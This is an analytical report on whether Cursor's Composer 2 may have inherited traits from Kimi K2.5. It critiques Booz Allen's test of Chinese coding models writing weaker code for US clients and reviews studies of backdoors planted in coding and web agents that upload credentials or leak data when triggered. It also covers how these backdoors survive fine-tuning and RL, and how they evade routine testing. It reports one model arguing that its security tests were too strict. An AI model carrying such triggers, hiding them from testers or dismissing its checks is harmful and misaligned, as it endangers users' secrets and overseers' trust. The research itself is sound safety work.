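Cursor's technical report does not test whether Composer's code varies with who requests it, and no outside group seems to have published such a test for Composer 2 or 2.5. There is therefore no evidence either way on whether Composer writes weaker code for some customers. Outsiders could run a basic test wherever Composer is still available by giving it and Kimi K2.5 the same tasks in the same harness and changing only the customer's name. If code quality differed between customers in Kimi K2.5 but not in Composer, Cursor's training probably removed the difference. A difference of similar size in both would suggest that Composer inherited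 it, provided that unrelated models given the same prompts did not show it too.

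## Booz Allen's comparison of five models and its critics, May to June 2026

In May 2026, Booz Allen (2026), an American consulting firm and defense contractor, tested whether Chinese models write less secure code for the US government. It compared four Chinese models with one American model and announced the results on June 5. One of the four was Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2.

In a webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the firm's researchers say that one of their customers, a large company, wanted to use a Chinese model for programming, and that the model behaved oddly when they tested it. They then designed a bigger experiment to see whether other models did the same. Their report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), concludes that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the client is the US government. The published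 figures support this conclusion reasonably well for one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, but only weakly for the others.

### Eight tasks and 27 conditions

The other models were MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which is made by the American company Anthropic. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, each model received eight programming tasks. In four, it wrote a program from scratch, such as a PayPal payment handler or an internal console for administrators. In three, it added a feature to existing code. In the last, it looked for security flaws in a program of about 700 lines, in which the researchers had planted ten.

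Much as CrowdStrike had done, the researchers added a short phrase to the system prompt to say who the code was for. They tested 27 conditions, including one with no client. The clients included a US federal agency, a US bank, China's central government, a Falun Gong organization and the Islamic State. Four harmless clients, such as a restaurant and a football fan club, served as controls.

The researchers also wrote five longer descriptions, or personas, for the model to adopt. Three of these told it that its code had to pass a security review and meet named security standards, while the neutral persona did not mention security. A comparison of the neutral persona with the US defense contractor would therefore change two things at once. The second of them can matter a lot. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code to their benchmark tasks, the share of programs that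 both worked and were secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points in three of the four models they retested. (In DeepSeek V4-Pro, it rose by only 1.1 points.)

Booz Allen labels its main result as a comparison between prompts with no client and prompts with the short phrase about a US federal agency, which would avoid this problem. But it also says that personas replaced the short phrases in experiments on writing, auditing and modifying code, which covers all eight tasks, so it's not entirely clear which prompts produced the main result.

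The team repeated key tests up to 15 times and ran prompts in English and Mandarin. It based its published findings on the English prompts.

### The reported results

For each model, Booz Allen published the change in a "vulnerability score" when the client was a US federal agency, and how often the model refused a separate set of tasks for US government agencies on subjects that are sensitive in China. The refusal rates below use the chart reading in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. In the webinar, one of the researchers also gives a refusal rate of about 2 percent for Claude.

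| Model | Change in vulnerability score, US federal agency | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The firm says it saw no model insert a backdoor and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. In the webinar, one of the researchers compares the code to a castle wall built with weak mortar but no secret gate.

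Other parts of the report suggest something more sinister, calling the vulnerabilities "highly obfuscated" and referring to "this level of tradecraft", a word normally associated with spying. Yet the flaws the firm listed for Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* are ordinary ones, such as hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and outdated encryption. Booz Allen writes that standard security scanners often missed the flaws, but it does not give the share they missed. Automated scanning was also one of the methods it used to score the code.

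The report's summary also states that the Chinese models wrote less secure code in general. It leaves out an exception, Kimi K2.5, which according to Help Net Security had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude.

Some accounts went further than the firm. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classified the findings as an AI incident, a category for harm that has already happened, on the grounds that the vulnerabilities were real. However, they were in programs that the researchers had requested for a test.

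Booz Allen has a financial interest in the subject because it sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government. In its report, the firm recommends that the United States develop better ways to evaluate foreign models, and mentions its own investment in doing so. It also recommends blocking Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. This doesn't make the results wrong, but readers need the underlying data to check them, and the firm published very little of it.

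### Too few programs for most of the conclusions

Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 of them, or 30 percent, for vulnerabilities. The appendix attributes the unscored tests to refusals. Refusals are unlikely to explain all of them, because the five models refused an average of only about 35 percent of tasks even when the tasks were chosen to be politically sensitive. Some of the unscored tests were probably audits or refusal tests, which produced no new program to score. The main report gives a different total, "more than 2,800 trials", without explaining how it relates to 3,389.

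The firm published no error bars or sample size for any model and client. Five models, eight tasks and 27 conditions make 1,080 combinations in English alone, so the 1,016 scored programs average less than one per combination. The firm repeated some tests 15 times, so others must have had very few results or none. It warns in its own appendix that a single run can mislead and that each combination needs enough runs to average out the variation.

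A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Booz Allen doesn't define its score precisely, but suppose that it counts flaws, that a program has one flaw on average, and that flaws occur independently. If the programs for one client contain $a$ flaws in total and those for another contain $b$, the standard error of the ratio between them, on a logarithmic scale, is about

$$SE\left(\ln\frac{b}{a}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

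If the two clients did not really differ, chance alone would produce changes between −51 and +105 percent in 95 out of 100 experiments with 15 programs per client. With 120 programs per client, enough for 15 repeats of all eight tasks, the range would be −22 to +29 percent. Booz Allen can't have had that many for every model, since five models and two clients would require 1,200 scored programs.

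The figures for MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude fall within the narrower range. Only Qwen3-Coder's rise falls outside both ranges. The ranges would be narrower if a typical program had more flaws, but flaws probably cluster in a few bad programs, which would make the ranges wider.

A 130 percent rise can also start from a small base. Booz Allen plots the models' ordinary scores on an axis from 0 to 3.5 but doesn't explain what one unit means, so the practical size of the rise is unclear.

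Program length may complicate the comparison further. In the appendix, the firm describes Kimi's result as a flat "vulnerability density", which suggests the score might be flaws per line of code. A model that writes longer programs would then look safer even if it made the same number of mistakes. In the webinar, one of the researchers says that Claude wrote a lot more code when the client was a federal agency. If it wrote 22 percent more code with the same number of flaws, its density would fall by 18 percent, which matches the published improvement. Length is a much less likely explanation for Qwen3-Coder's result, because its programs would have to be less than half as long.

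The firm's data collection may have exaggerated some effects. Its software runs extra tests when it finds signs of a difference. This is a sensible way to use a limited budget, but the early differences that trigger extra tests are more likely than average to be due to chance. If the early runs stay in the final figures, they push the estimate up. Researchers can avoid this by reporting only the extra runs.

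### The missing controls

Booz Allen chose useful controls, including a restaurant and China's central government, but published no vulnerability figures for them. If Qwen3-Coder's score also rose sharply for the restaurant, its rise for a federal agency would be much less interesting. If it rose for China's central government too, the likely cause would be something about government work in general, such as longer programs or outdated standards, rather than hostility to the United States.

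The firm also withheld its scores for Tibet, Falun Gong and the other clients that CrowdStrike had used with DeepSeek-R1. Those scores would have shown whether CrowdStrike's 2025 result extends to four newer models. The report says subjects such as Taiwanese independence led to refusals or to "noticeably more vulnerable code", but gives no numbers. It also omits how many of the ten planted flaws each model found in the audit, and whether that number depended on the client.

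One American model is also too few to support conclusions about country of origin. Claude Opus 4.6 differs from the Chinese models in developer and price, and its weights are closed. Testing several American open-weight models would have helped show whether the pattern is limited to Chinese models, common among cheaper models, or specific to Qwen3-Coder.

DeepSeek's small rise gives little support to a general claim about Chinese models and American clients. In the September 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, American clients had received the most secure code. The US government nonetheless singled out DeepSeek in October 2026, telling federal civilian agencies to remove the company's products and anything developed with them, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

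### Refusals "in all cases"

In the refusal test, a model might refuse to help the US military track Chinese ships because the task involves China or because it involves military work. To distinguish between these reasons, the researchers also wrote versions of their tasks about Russia. For example, one pair asked for a war game about an invasion, with a different invader in each version. If a model refuses only the Chinese version, the refusal is probably related to China.

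Booz Allen writes that every Chinese vendor's model completed the Russia versions of the tasks and refused the China versions "in all cases", and that this held for all five vendors. But the fifth vendor is Anthropic, whose model refused only 2 percent of the tasks. In the webinar, the researchers soften the claim to refusals "every time or almost every time".

Booz Allen's chart contradicts even the softer version of the claim for most of the models. The appendix describes 20 prompts with two versions each, but lists only 20 prompts in total, 11 about China and 9 about Russia. If the chart covers only the China versions, every Chinese model should have a refusal rate at or near 100 percent, but the highest is 80 percent. If it covers all 20 prompts, a model that behaved as described would refuse 11 of them, or 55 percent.

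Qwen3-Coder, at 54 percent, fits the second reading almost perfectly, but the other models don't. Under that reading, DeepSeek's 8 percent would mean that it refused at most about 15 percent of the China versions. MiniMax's 80 percent would mean that it also refused more than half of the Russia versions, so many of its refusals would be unrelated to China. MiniMax's reasoning during an air-defense task supports this, since it included a rule against helping with military systems of any kind.

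Two of the China prompts have no Russian counterpart. One asks for a secure messaging application for Uyghurs abroad, and the other for an application for whistleblowers. The example that Booz Allen prints above its refusal chart is very close to the whistleblower prompt, so readers see a task with no Russian comparison.

A table of refusals by model, prompt and version would clear up all of this. Even without one, the gap between Claude's 2 percent and the 32, 54 and 80 percent for three of the Chinese models is probably too large to be accidental. DeepSeek's 8 percent is less clear. The model certainly has political restrictions. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test published in July, it complied 55 percentage points less often with requests involving factual criticism of China than with harmless ones. Its restrictions may therefore apply more to political writing than to programming, although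 a filter run by the hosting company could also have contributed.

### Would anyone write such a prompt?

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He thought its prompts were unnatural because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding model about working for the FBI. He also argued that adding political or institutional keywords may by itself change a model's output. He thought there was too little published evidence to verify that the client's identity caused the difference, or to generalize from these models to Chinese models in general.

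Booz Allen replied that introducing specific context is a best practice when testing models. Its researchers said in the webinar that ordinary developers, particularly at start-ups, do mention the client, for instance to explain that a login system is for a federal contract and must be production quality.

That is believable, and it answers the complaint about realism fairly well, but not the complaint about causes. Evidence that people mention federal agencies in their prompts doesn't show that Qwen3-Coder treats these agencies worse than a bank or a restaurant. The unpublished controls are the best available evidence on that question.

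Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who previously worked at the RAND Corporation, was more favorable. He called the study credible and its overall findings unsurprising, but he thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice". He also found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers, and suspected they were a side effect of training the models to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

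Heim's best point is a different reply to Olejnik. A coding agent reads the project's files, so it may learn who the client is even if no prompt mentions it. Many source files begin with a license header naming the company or agency that owns the code. If a model's behavior depends on the client, such a header could be enough to change it. Package names, internal documentation and email addresses could presumably have the same effect.

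Booz Allen put the client's identity in the system prompt, so it didn't test this. Later research on other repository files suggests that a model won't necessarily react strongly to what it reads in them. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) studied the instruction files that coding agents load automatically at the start of a session. They wrote files that discouraged defensive checks and tested them on 36 tasks with three combinations of agent and model. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern.

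A name in a header influences a model much less than an instruction does, so an accidental bias might well have no measurable effect there. A deliberately trained trigger could be different, because training can make a model respond very strongly to a small cue. To test this, researchers could give an agent two copies of the same repository that differ only in the owner named in the files, and repeat each task many times. Repetition is essential because in about one in seven of the pairs that Santos de Moura and colleagues compared, only one of the two solutions was secure, and the file improved security as often as it worsened it.

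Even a small difference could matter more over time. Sun and colleagues point out that once a project accepts vulnerable code, later agents can use it as a template and produce more. They studied only one step of this cycle, so how quickly the effect would grow is unknown.

### Does political training explain the weaker code?

CrowdStrike had suggested much the same cause as Heim, and Booz Allen's figures can be used to check it crudely. If training a model to refuse political requests also damages its code, the models that refuse most should show the largest rises. MiniMax and Qwen3-Coder refused most and had the two largest rises, but with only four models, this would happen by chance one time in six. MiniMax also refused far more often than Qwen3-Coder, yet had less than a sixth of its rise.

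The firm's researchers propose a more specific mechanism in the webinar. They say that when the client was a federal agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning debating what Chinese policy allowed, even though the task was ordinary programming, and then produced worse code. Similarly, in the air-defense task, the MiniMax model quoted its rule against military work, wrote the program anyway, and imported six software packages that don't exist. This resembles the partly suppressed refusal that could explain CrowdStrike's results.

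The mechanism doesn't fit the main result very well, though. The researchers could see the full reasoning of DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, and none of those models' vulnerability scores rose by more than 20 percent. Qwen3-Coder's score rose by far the most, but the researchers could see only part of its reasoning.

Where the models ran also matters. A representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, but the report lists locally hosted copies among the ways the team accessed them. Heim thought models accessed online may be more prone to bias. A company that further trains a downloaded base model inherits only what is in the weights, so results from an online service may not apply to its agent.

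### A later test of Qwen3-Coder

In October 2026, Hirundo, which sells a service for removing political bias from Chinese models, published its own test of Qwen3-Coder. Luria reports that the model was 19 percent more likely to produce a hackable application when the client was a US defense contractor than when it was a Chinese one. The rates were 70 and 59 percent, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. Even when the prompt asked for secure code, the US contractor's applications were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

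This supports the direction of Booz Allen's result for the one model where the evidence was already strongest. It also improves on Booz Allen's method by comparing two clients in the same industry and counting the applications in which an attack worked.

The size of the effect is harder to compare. Hirundo counted applications with at least one successful attack, so an application with five flaws counts the same as one with a single flaw. If exploitable flaws occur independently, rates of 59 and 70 percent correspond to averages of about 0.89 and 1.20 flaws per application, an increase of 35 percent, which is still far below Booz Allen's 130 percent. The two companies used different tasks and clients, and possibly different versions of the model, so both may be right. A company choosing a base model would be safer assuming an effect closer to Hirundo's, since Booz Allen gave no indication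 of how uncertain its figure is.

Hirundo also has a commercial interest, so a test by a group without one would be more convincing. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models with a more cautious finding than Booz Allen's, that the models' behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

### Kimi K2.5 and the users of Composer 2

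The result for Kimi K2.5 is somewhat reassuring for Composer 2's users. Booz Allen had good reason to report a problem with a Chinese model, yet it wrote that Kimi "performed best overall". Kimi's vulnerability score did not change when the client was a US federal agency. But with only 15 programs per client, the true score could still have risen or fallen by half or more. The result also covers only one client, and Kimi might write weaker code for a Tibetan bank or a Uyghur organization. Booz Allen has tested such clients but has not published the scores.

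Kimi's code may still be unsafe despite its low score relative to four other models. Wu and colleagues found that its successor, Kimi K3, tended to leave out any defense that the specification did not state explicitly. When the model's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes generated arguments that the test was too strict.

Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of the politically sensitive tasks. In its English-language reasoning for an American user, it cited the ban on Falun Gong under Chinese law. The appendix's claim that Kimi had "the same refusal rate as other models" is wrong, because the other models' rates range from 2 to 80 percent. Kimi combined these refusals with flat code security, which is mild evidence that political training does not have to make a model's code less secure for American clients.

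Kimi's political answers may also depend on the language of the prompt. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7 percent when prompted in English. Booz Allen's Mandarin results might therefore differ from its English ones.

Composer 2 could have inherited Kimi's refusals, its flat code security, both or neither. The refusals would be easier to check, because anyone with access to both models could count how often each declines harmless programming tasks for clients that Kimi tends to turn away, such as a Falun Gong organization. The count would not require a security expert or an AI judge.

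## A planted backdoor followed through a coding agent's training, October 2025 to October 2026

Outsiders can't track what Composer 2 kept from Kimi K2.5 through each stage of Cursor's training. But researchers can study the same question by planting a backdoor in a small open-weight model, giving the model the kind of clean training an agent developer would use, and measuring the attack success rate after each stage.

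### Customer-service and web agents

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a company downloads a compromised base model and trains it further on clean data. Their agents did customer service and web browsing rather than programming. On the benchmark τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to handle requests from simulated shop or airline customers, and on WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. When the agent read something containing the trigger, the backdoor made it send private information to an outside server. The agent could then finish the task as usual.

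For τ-Bench, the team trained the compromised models on up to 5,000 clean examples, and attack success stayed above 90 percent. For WebArena, it used a clean version of the same dataset it had poisoned, which should have been a good way to overwrite the backdoor, but attack success stayed at 100 percent. The agents got better at their tasks during this training, at least initially, so a developer who tracked only task success would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

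The clean training on τ-Bench was light, though. It made two passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 32, or only about 310 updates of the weights, and the team used a low learning rate, which keeps each update small. The team had also used many poisoned examples to plant the backdoors. High survival under these conditions doesn't show that a backdoor would withstand more extensive supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

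In an early version of the paper, which had no reinforcement learning (RL) experiments, Boisvert and colleagues predicted that RL scored only by the task's outcome would probably not remove a backdoor and might even reinforce it. They later tested this on τ-Bench's shop tasks. RL raised task success from 35.4 percent to about 45 percent, while attack success fell only from 99.7 to 99.6 percent. An agent that leaks a customer's details and then completes the order gets the same reward as one that only completes the order.

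This supports the prediction that RL would not remove the backdoor. It can't test the prediction about reinforcement, because a rate of 99.7 percent has almost no room to rise. The model had also learned its backdoor from poisoned examples in the fine-tuning just before RL. A company that downloads a compromised base would normally do its own clean SFT before RL, which might leave the backdoor much weaker.

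### Three coding models through SFT and RL

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues published an experiment on coding agents that covers both stages. They planted the same backdoor in three of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen coding models, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. When an agent read code containing the trigger, it issued a command to upload a file of passwords and other credentials to an attacker's server.

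The team then acted as a developer who knew nothing about the backdoor. For SFT, it used 5,000 recorded sessions in which an agent had fixed a problem in a code repository. Each model received 3,000 updates with eight sessions per update, or nearly five passes through the sessions. None of the repair tasks in these sessions had appeared in the data used to plant or test the backdoor.

The team ran RL for 150 steps using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on a pool of 1,600 repository tasks, with four attempts at each task. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its solution fixed the problem, partial credit for resembling the correct solution if it didn't, and nothing if it produced no solution.

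To measure attack success, the researchers cut off 100 recorded sessions partway through, inserted the trigger, and checked whether the model's next response contained the upload command. As a control, they gave the model the same sessions without the trigger. The main test put the trigger at a random point in the session, and a second test put it at the earliest possible point, when the agent had done little or no work.

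| Model | Random point: before SFT | After SFT | After RL | Earliest point: after SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT disabled the backdoor on 80 to 93 percent of the triggered inputs in the main test, and RL then changed the result by at most one input in 100. In the team's checks during RL, the agents never issued the command on the 100 clean inputs, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the remaining backdoor.

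After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model issued the command on 20 percent of inputs when the trigger appeared at a random point, but on only 2 percent when it appeared at the earliest point. A tester who knew the exact trigger but tried it only at the start of a session could have concluded that the backdoor was almost gone.

Another 3,100 SFT updates on the original 5,000 sessions reduced this model's rate only from 20 to 17 percent. The team then took a copy of the model saved near the end of that run and trained it on 4,871 unused sessions, and the rate fell to 2 percent. That suggests new material matters more than repetition. But the new sessions were also ones in which the agent had failed to fix the problem, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. The team didn't establish whether the model was still as good at programming afterwards.

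### The rise from 6 to 12 percent

The 30-billion-parameter model's rate doubled during RL in the earliest-point test. If this were a real effect, it would mean that ordinary training on harmless tasks had strengthened a hidden attack. But the doubling consists of six extra inputs out of 100. Treating the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{100} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.040$$

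The rise is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 14 percent of the time. The table contains six comparisons between SFT and RL, so one gap of this size would not be surprising even if RL had no effect on any of the models.

The calculation may be slightly too pessimistic, because the team used the same 100 inputs before and after RL. If six more inputs triggered the backdoor after RL and none stopped triggering it, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The published rates don't show how many inputs changed in each direction. Even a 3 percent probability would be weak evidence, because this result is the most striking of six.

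Differences between training runs are probably a bigger source of uncertainty. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, three runs of one recipe that differed only in random seed had final attack success rates ranging from 3.8 to 20 percent. Zhan and colleagues report a single RL run for each row of the table, so a second run might have shown no rise, or a larger one.

An earlier version of the experiment gave better evidence of a rise. In that version, some repair tasks could appear in more than one of the datasets used for planting, SFT and testing. The training procedures were otherwise the same.

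| Model and position of trigger | Tasks kept separate: after SFT, after RL | Tasks partly shared: after SFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, random point | 8%, 7% | 49%, 55% |
| 7 billion, random point | 20%, 20% | 40%, 44% |
| 7 billion, earliest point | 2%, 2% | 51%, 70% |

The rise from 51 to 70 percent is about 2.8 standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce. But when the team separated the tasks properly, the same model in the same test stayed at 2 percent. RL may strengthen only backdoors that are still fairly active when it begins, or the earlier result may have depended on the shared tasks. Zhan and colleagues leave open both the cause of the rises and whether they would happen again. (The much stronger amplification that Lai and colleagues found a month later came from a different kind of experiment.)

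The table also shows how much the backdoor's survival depends on the details of the data. Two versions of nearly the same procedure left the smallest model with rates of 8 percent and 49 percent, so "20 percent after SFT" can't be taken as a typical survival rate for backdoors in models of that size.

### Why SFT disturbs a backdoor more than RL does

A finding about ordinary skills probably explains the difference between the two stages. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or RL. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated tasks that the original could already do. When the two methods produced equal performance on the new task, the models trained with RL had lost less performance on the unrelated ones.

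The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the same probability after training. The sum is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages the sum over the questions. In the language models, a curve fitted to this average accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

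RL keeps the model closer to the original because it trains only on the model's own attempts. It makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but the model was already fairly likely to give all of them. SFT pulls the model toward answers that someone else wrote, even if it was very unlikely to produce them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the same explanation and reports that SFT also causes much less forgetting when its examples come from recent versions of the model being trained.

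Neither study tested a backdoor. But a backdoor is an old behavior stored in the same weights as the model's skills, so a training method that disturbs old behavior less should usually leave more of a backdoor in place. Zhan and colleagues took their sessions from a public collection. If this reasoning holds, a company that fine-tunes a base model on that model's own successful sessions might remove less of a backdoor than they did. Repeating their experiment with both kinds of sessions would be a fairly easy test.

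SFT doesn't always weaken a backdoor, either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the models learned the backdoor during pretraining, before they learned to work as agents. After pretraining, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on about 30 percent of triggered prompts. That rose to 92 percent after clean SFT on command-line use and was 92.7 percent after RL. The model had apparently learned the association during pretraining but could not reliably act on it until SFT taught it how to issue commands.

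### Two properties linked to survival

Zhan and colleagues link a backdoor's survival through SFT to two properties of the compromised model at release. One is the backdoor's initial strength, meaning how probable the model makes the harmful command when the trigger is present. Two backdoors that both work on 100 inputs out of 100 can still differ in strength, because the harmful command may be only slightly more likely than the ordinary next step in one model and almost certain in the other. Clean training has to lower the probability much further in the second model before the agent does something else.

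The other property is the backdoor's compatibility with clean training. SFT on ordinary repair tasks also changes weights that the backdoor uses, which can make the harmful command more or less likely. In all three models in the main experiment, measurements before SFT predicted that clean training would at first weaken the backdoor, which is consistent with the large drop that followed.

The researchers tested the explanation by making variants of one compromised model and giving each the same SFT. Among variants with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23 percent of triggered inputs after SFT, and the strongest on up to 95 percent. Survival also generally rose with compatibility, though less steadily. The team could not vary either property entirely on its own, and it used the earlier data with partly shared tasks for this comparison. The compatibility measurement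 describes only the start of training, so it doesn't predict the whole course of SFT or the effect of RL.

When the researchers prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, its attack success rate after both SFT and RL was 76 percent, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary backdoor.

These properties help explain the results, but a company can't use them to screen a model it has downloaded. Measuring either one requires examples of the trigger and the harmful action, which the company doesn't have.

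### How closely the experiments resemble a commercial agent

The 30-billion-parameter model is a poor stand-in for the base of a real product. Before the researchers planted the backdoor, it solved 33.7 percent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs. It solved 6.7 percent afterwards and 4.7 percent after the clean training. A company would reject a base model that had become so much worse, so a real attacker would need to plant the backdoor with less damage. The experiment doesn't show whether such a backdoor would be easier or harder to remove.

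The two smaller models solved none of the benchmark tasks before the experiment and scored 6.7 and 9 percent at the end. All three models were still too weak to sell as agents.

RL also used a learning rate 100 times lower than SFT and a twentieth as many updates. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate that SFT could have moved the weights about 2,000 times as far as RL. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 20 of 300 benchmark tasks before RL and 27 after, a gain of only about one standard error. The other two models didn't improve. It is not surprising that RL had little effect on the backdoor if it barely changed what the agents could do.

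Other experiments partly answer this objection by showing that RL can noticeably improve an agent without removing its backdoor. In the τ-Bench experiment, RL raised task success by about ten percentage points and left the backdoor intact. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, RL made the agents much more accurate at writing commands, but the attack success rate of the largest model hardly changed. None of these runs is close in scale or variety to Cursor's training of Composer 2, though, and the drop to 2 percent after SFT on new sessions suggests that training like Cursor's could remove more of a backdoor than 150 steps of RL did.

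For these tests, Zhan's and Boisvert's teams both assumed that the developer's own training data was clean. That isn't guaranteed, because developers often collect SFT examples by letting a stronger agent work on live websites. Boisvert's team simulated this with pages containing hidden instructions to leak data, and the stronger agent obeyed some of them. A smaller agent obeyed the same instructions in 41 percent of its web tasks before training on the resulting sessions and 92 percent afterward. A company could therefore weaken an inherited backdoor with SFT while adding a new one.

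The planted behaviors were also simple. In the coding experiments, a trigger set off one fixed command. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* leaves open whether a subtler behavior, such as inserting a different security flaw into each code base, could be equally durable. The results therefore give little evidence about whether further training would remove the kind of weakness that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen reported, which is a shift in average code quality rather than a fixed command.

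### What a low rate means for an agent that acts thousands of times

The drop in attack success from 100 percent to 7 or 8 percent is a large improvement for a single encounter with the trigger. But a popular coding agent opens an enormous number of files, so an attacker who gets the trigger into a widely used software package doesn't need it to work every time. If agents read the package 10,000 times, a rate of 8 percent would lead to about 800 upload commands, and even 2 percent would lead to about 200.

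The chance of at least one success in $n$ encounters is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

where $p$ is the attack success rate and the encounters are independent. With a rate of 2 percent and 100 encounters, the chance is 87 percent.

Real encounters are not fully independent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest model issued the harmful command in 1.8 percent of individual attempts with one type of trigger. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk, 44 percent of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5 percent did, because the harmful commands were concentrated on certain prompts.

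One customer who repeats the same task may therefore be fairly safe or may be attacked repeatedly. An attacker who reaches thousands of different projects gets close to the average rate, so the estimates of 800 and 200 commands don't require independence. They do assume that those projects resemble the test inputs.

The rates Zhan and colleagues measured could also understate the risk in a full session. They checked only the model's next response after the cut-off point, and always took its most likely answer. A working agent may take dozens more steps with the trigger still in view, and commercial systems often choose among likely answers at random. On the other hand, the researchers counted commands the model issued, not files an attacker received, and a network that blocked unknown addresses would stop the upload.

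Even a tester who knew the trigger would need to run about 3,000 triggered inputs, with the backdoor failing on every one, to show with 95 percent confidence that it worked less than once in 1,000 encounters.

How much a low rate matters depends on the behavior. An ordinary coding agent practically never sends its user's passwords to a stranger, so a 2 percent rate is almost entirely added risk. One stolen password can keep working until someone changes it. But every agent writes some insecure code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 19 flawed programs per 100 in CrowdStrike's baseline. If an inherited bias raised that to 21, the customer's overall risk would rise only modestly, but the bias would be very hard to detect.

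## When reward strengthens an inherited behavior, November 2026

In the October experiments, reinforcement learning (RL) mostly left planted backdoors unchanged. In November 2026, Lai and colleagues reported a case in which RL made a planted behavior much more common. They planted a habit so weak that it almost never appeared, then ran RL on clean data with an ordinary reward. By the end of training, the habit appeared on a large share of the training questions.

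The habit was to send a question to an outside service and use the reply. The replies were correct, so a model that used the service got more answers right, but whoever ran the service could read everything the model sent. The team tested two small models, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 4.5. Three of the four authors work at Anthropic.

### From almost never to most of the time

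Before RL, the models consulted the service on 0 to 0.2 percent of questions. Afterwards, they did so on 40 to 98 percent of the training questions and on 13 to 30 percent of questions from two datasets they had not trained on. The highest rate before RL was one question in 500. The team's tests used 200 to 500 questions, so a company that ran a test of that size just before RL could easily have found nothing.

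The change came suddenly. Qwen3-8B showed no visible sign of the habit for the first 144 steps of RL, but by step 300 it consulted the service on nearly every training question. Haiku began to change around step 40 and reached about 98 percent in the main run. It reached only 40 to 65 percent in three repeat runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

In another version, the habit depended on a trigger. After RL, Qwen3-8B consulted the service on about 30 percent of unseen questions that contained the trigger, up from about 1 percent, and still never did so on questions without it. Haiku consulted the service on about 73 percent of questions with the trigger but also on about 7 percent of those without it, often enough that routine testing would probably reveal the habit.

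A developer who watched only accuracy, the usual measure of progress, would have thought training was going well. In one run, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on training questions rose from 44 to 97 percent, while its use of the service rose from 2 to 97 percent. Partway through, it consulted the service on 81 percent of questions and got 91 percent right. If the service was always right and the model's own answers were still right 44 percent of the time, its accuracy would have been about 89 percent, so nearly all the improvement seems to have come from the service.

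The experiment's tasks were very different from fixing bugs in a repository. They were mostly multiple-choice questions, math problems and database queries, and the model could use a tool only once per question. The service also had the right answer to every question in training and testing, which a real service would not. Training can strengthen the habit only if the training environment allows outgoing connections.

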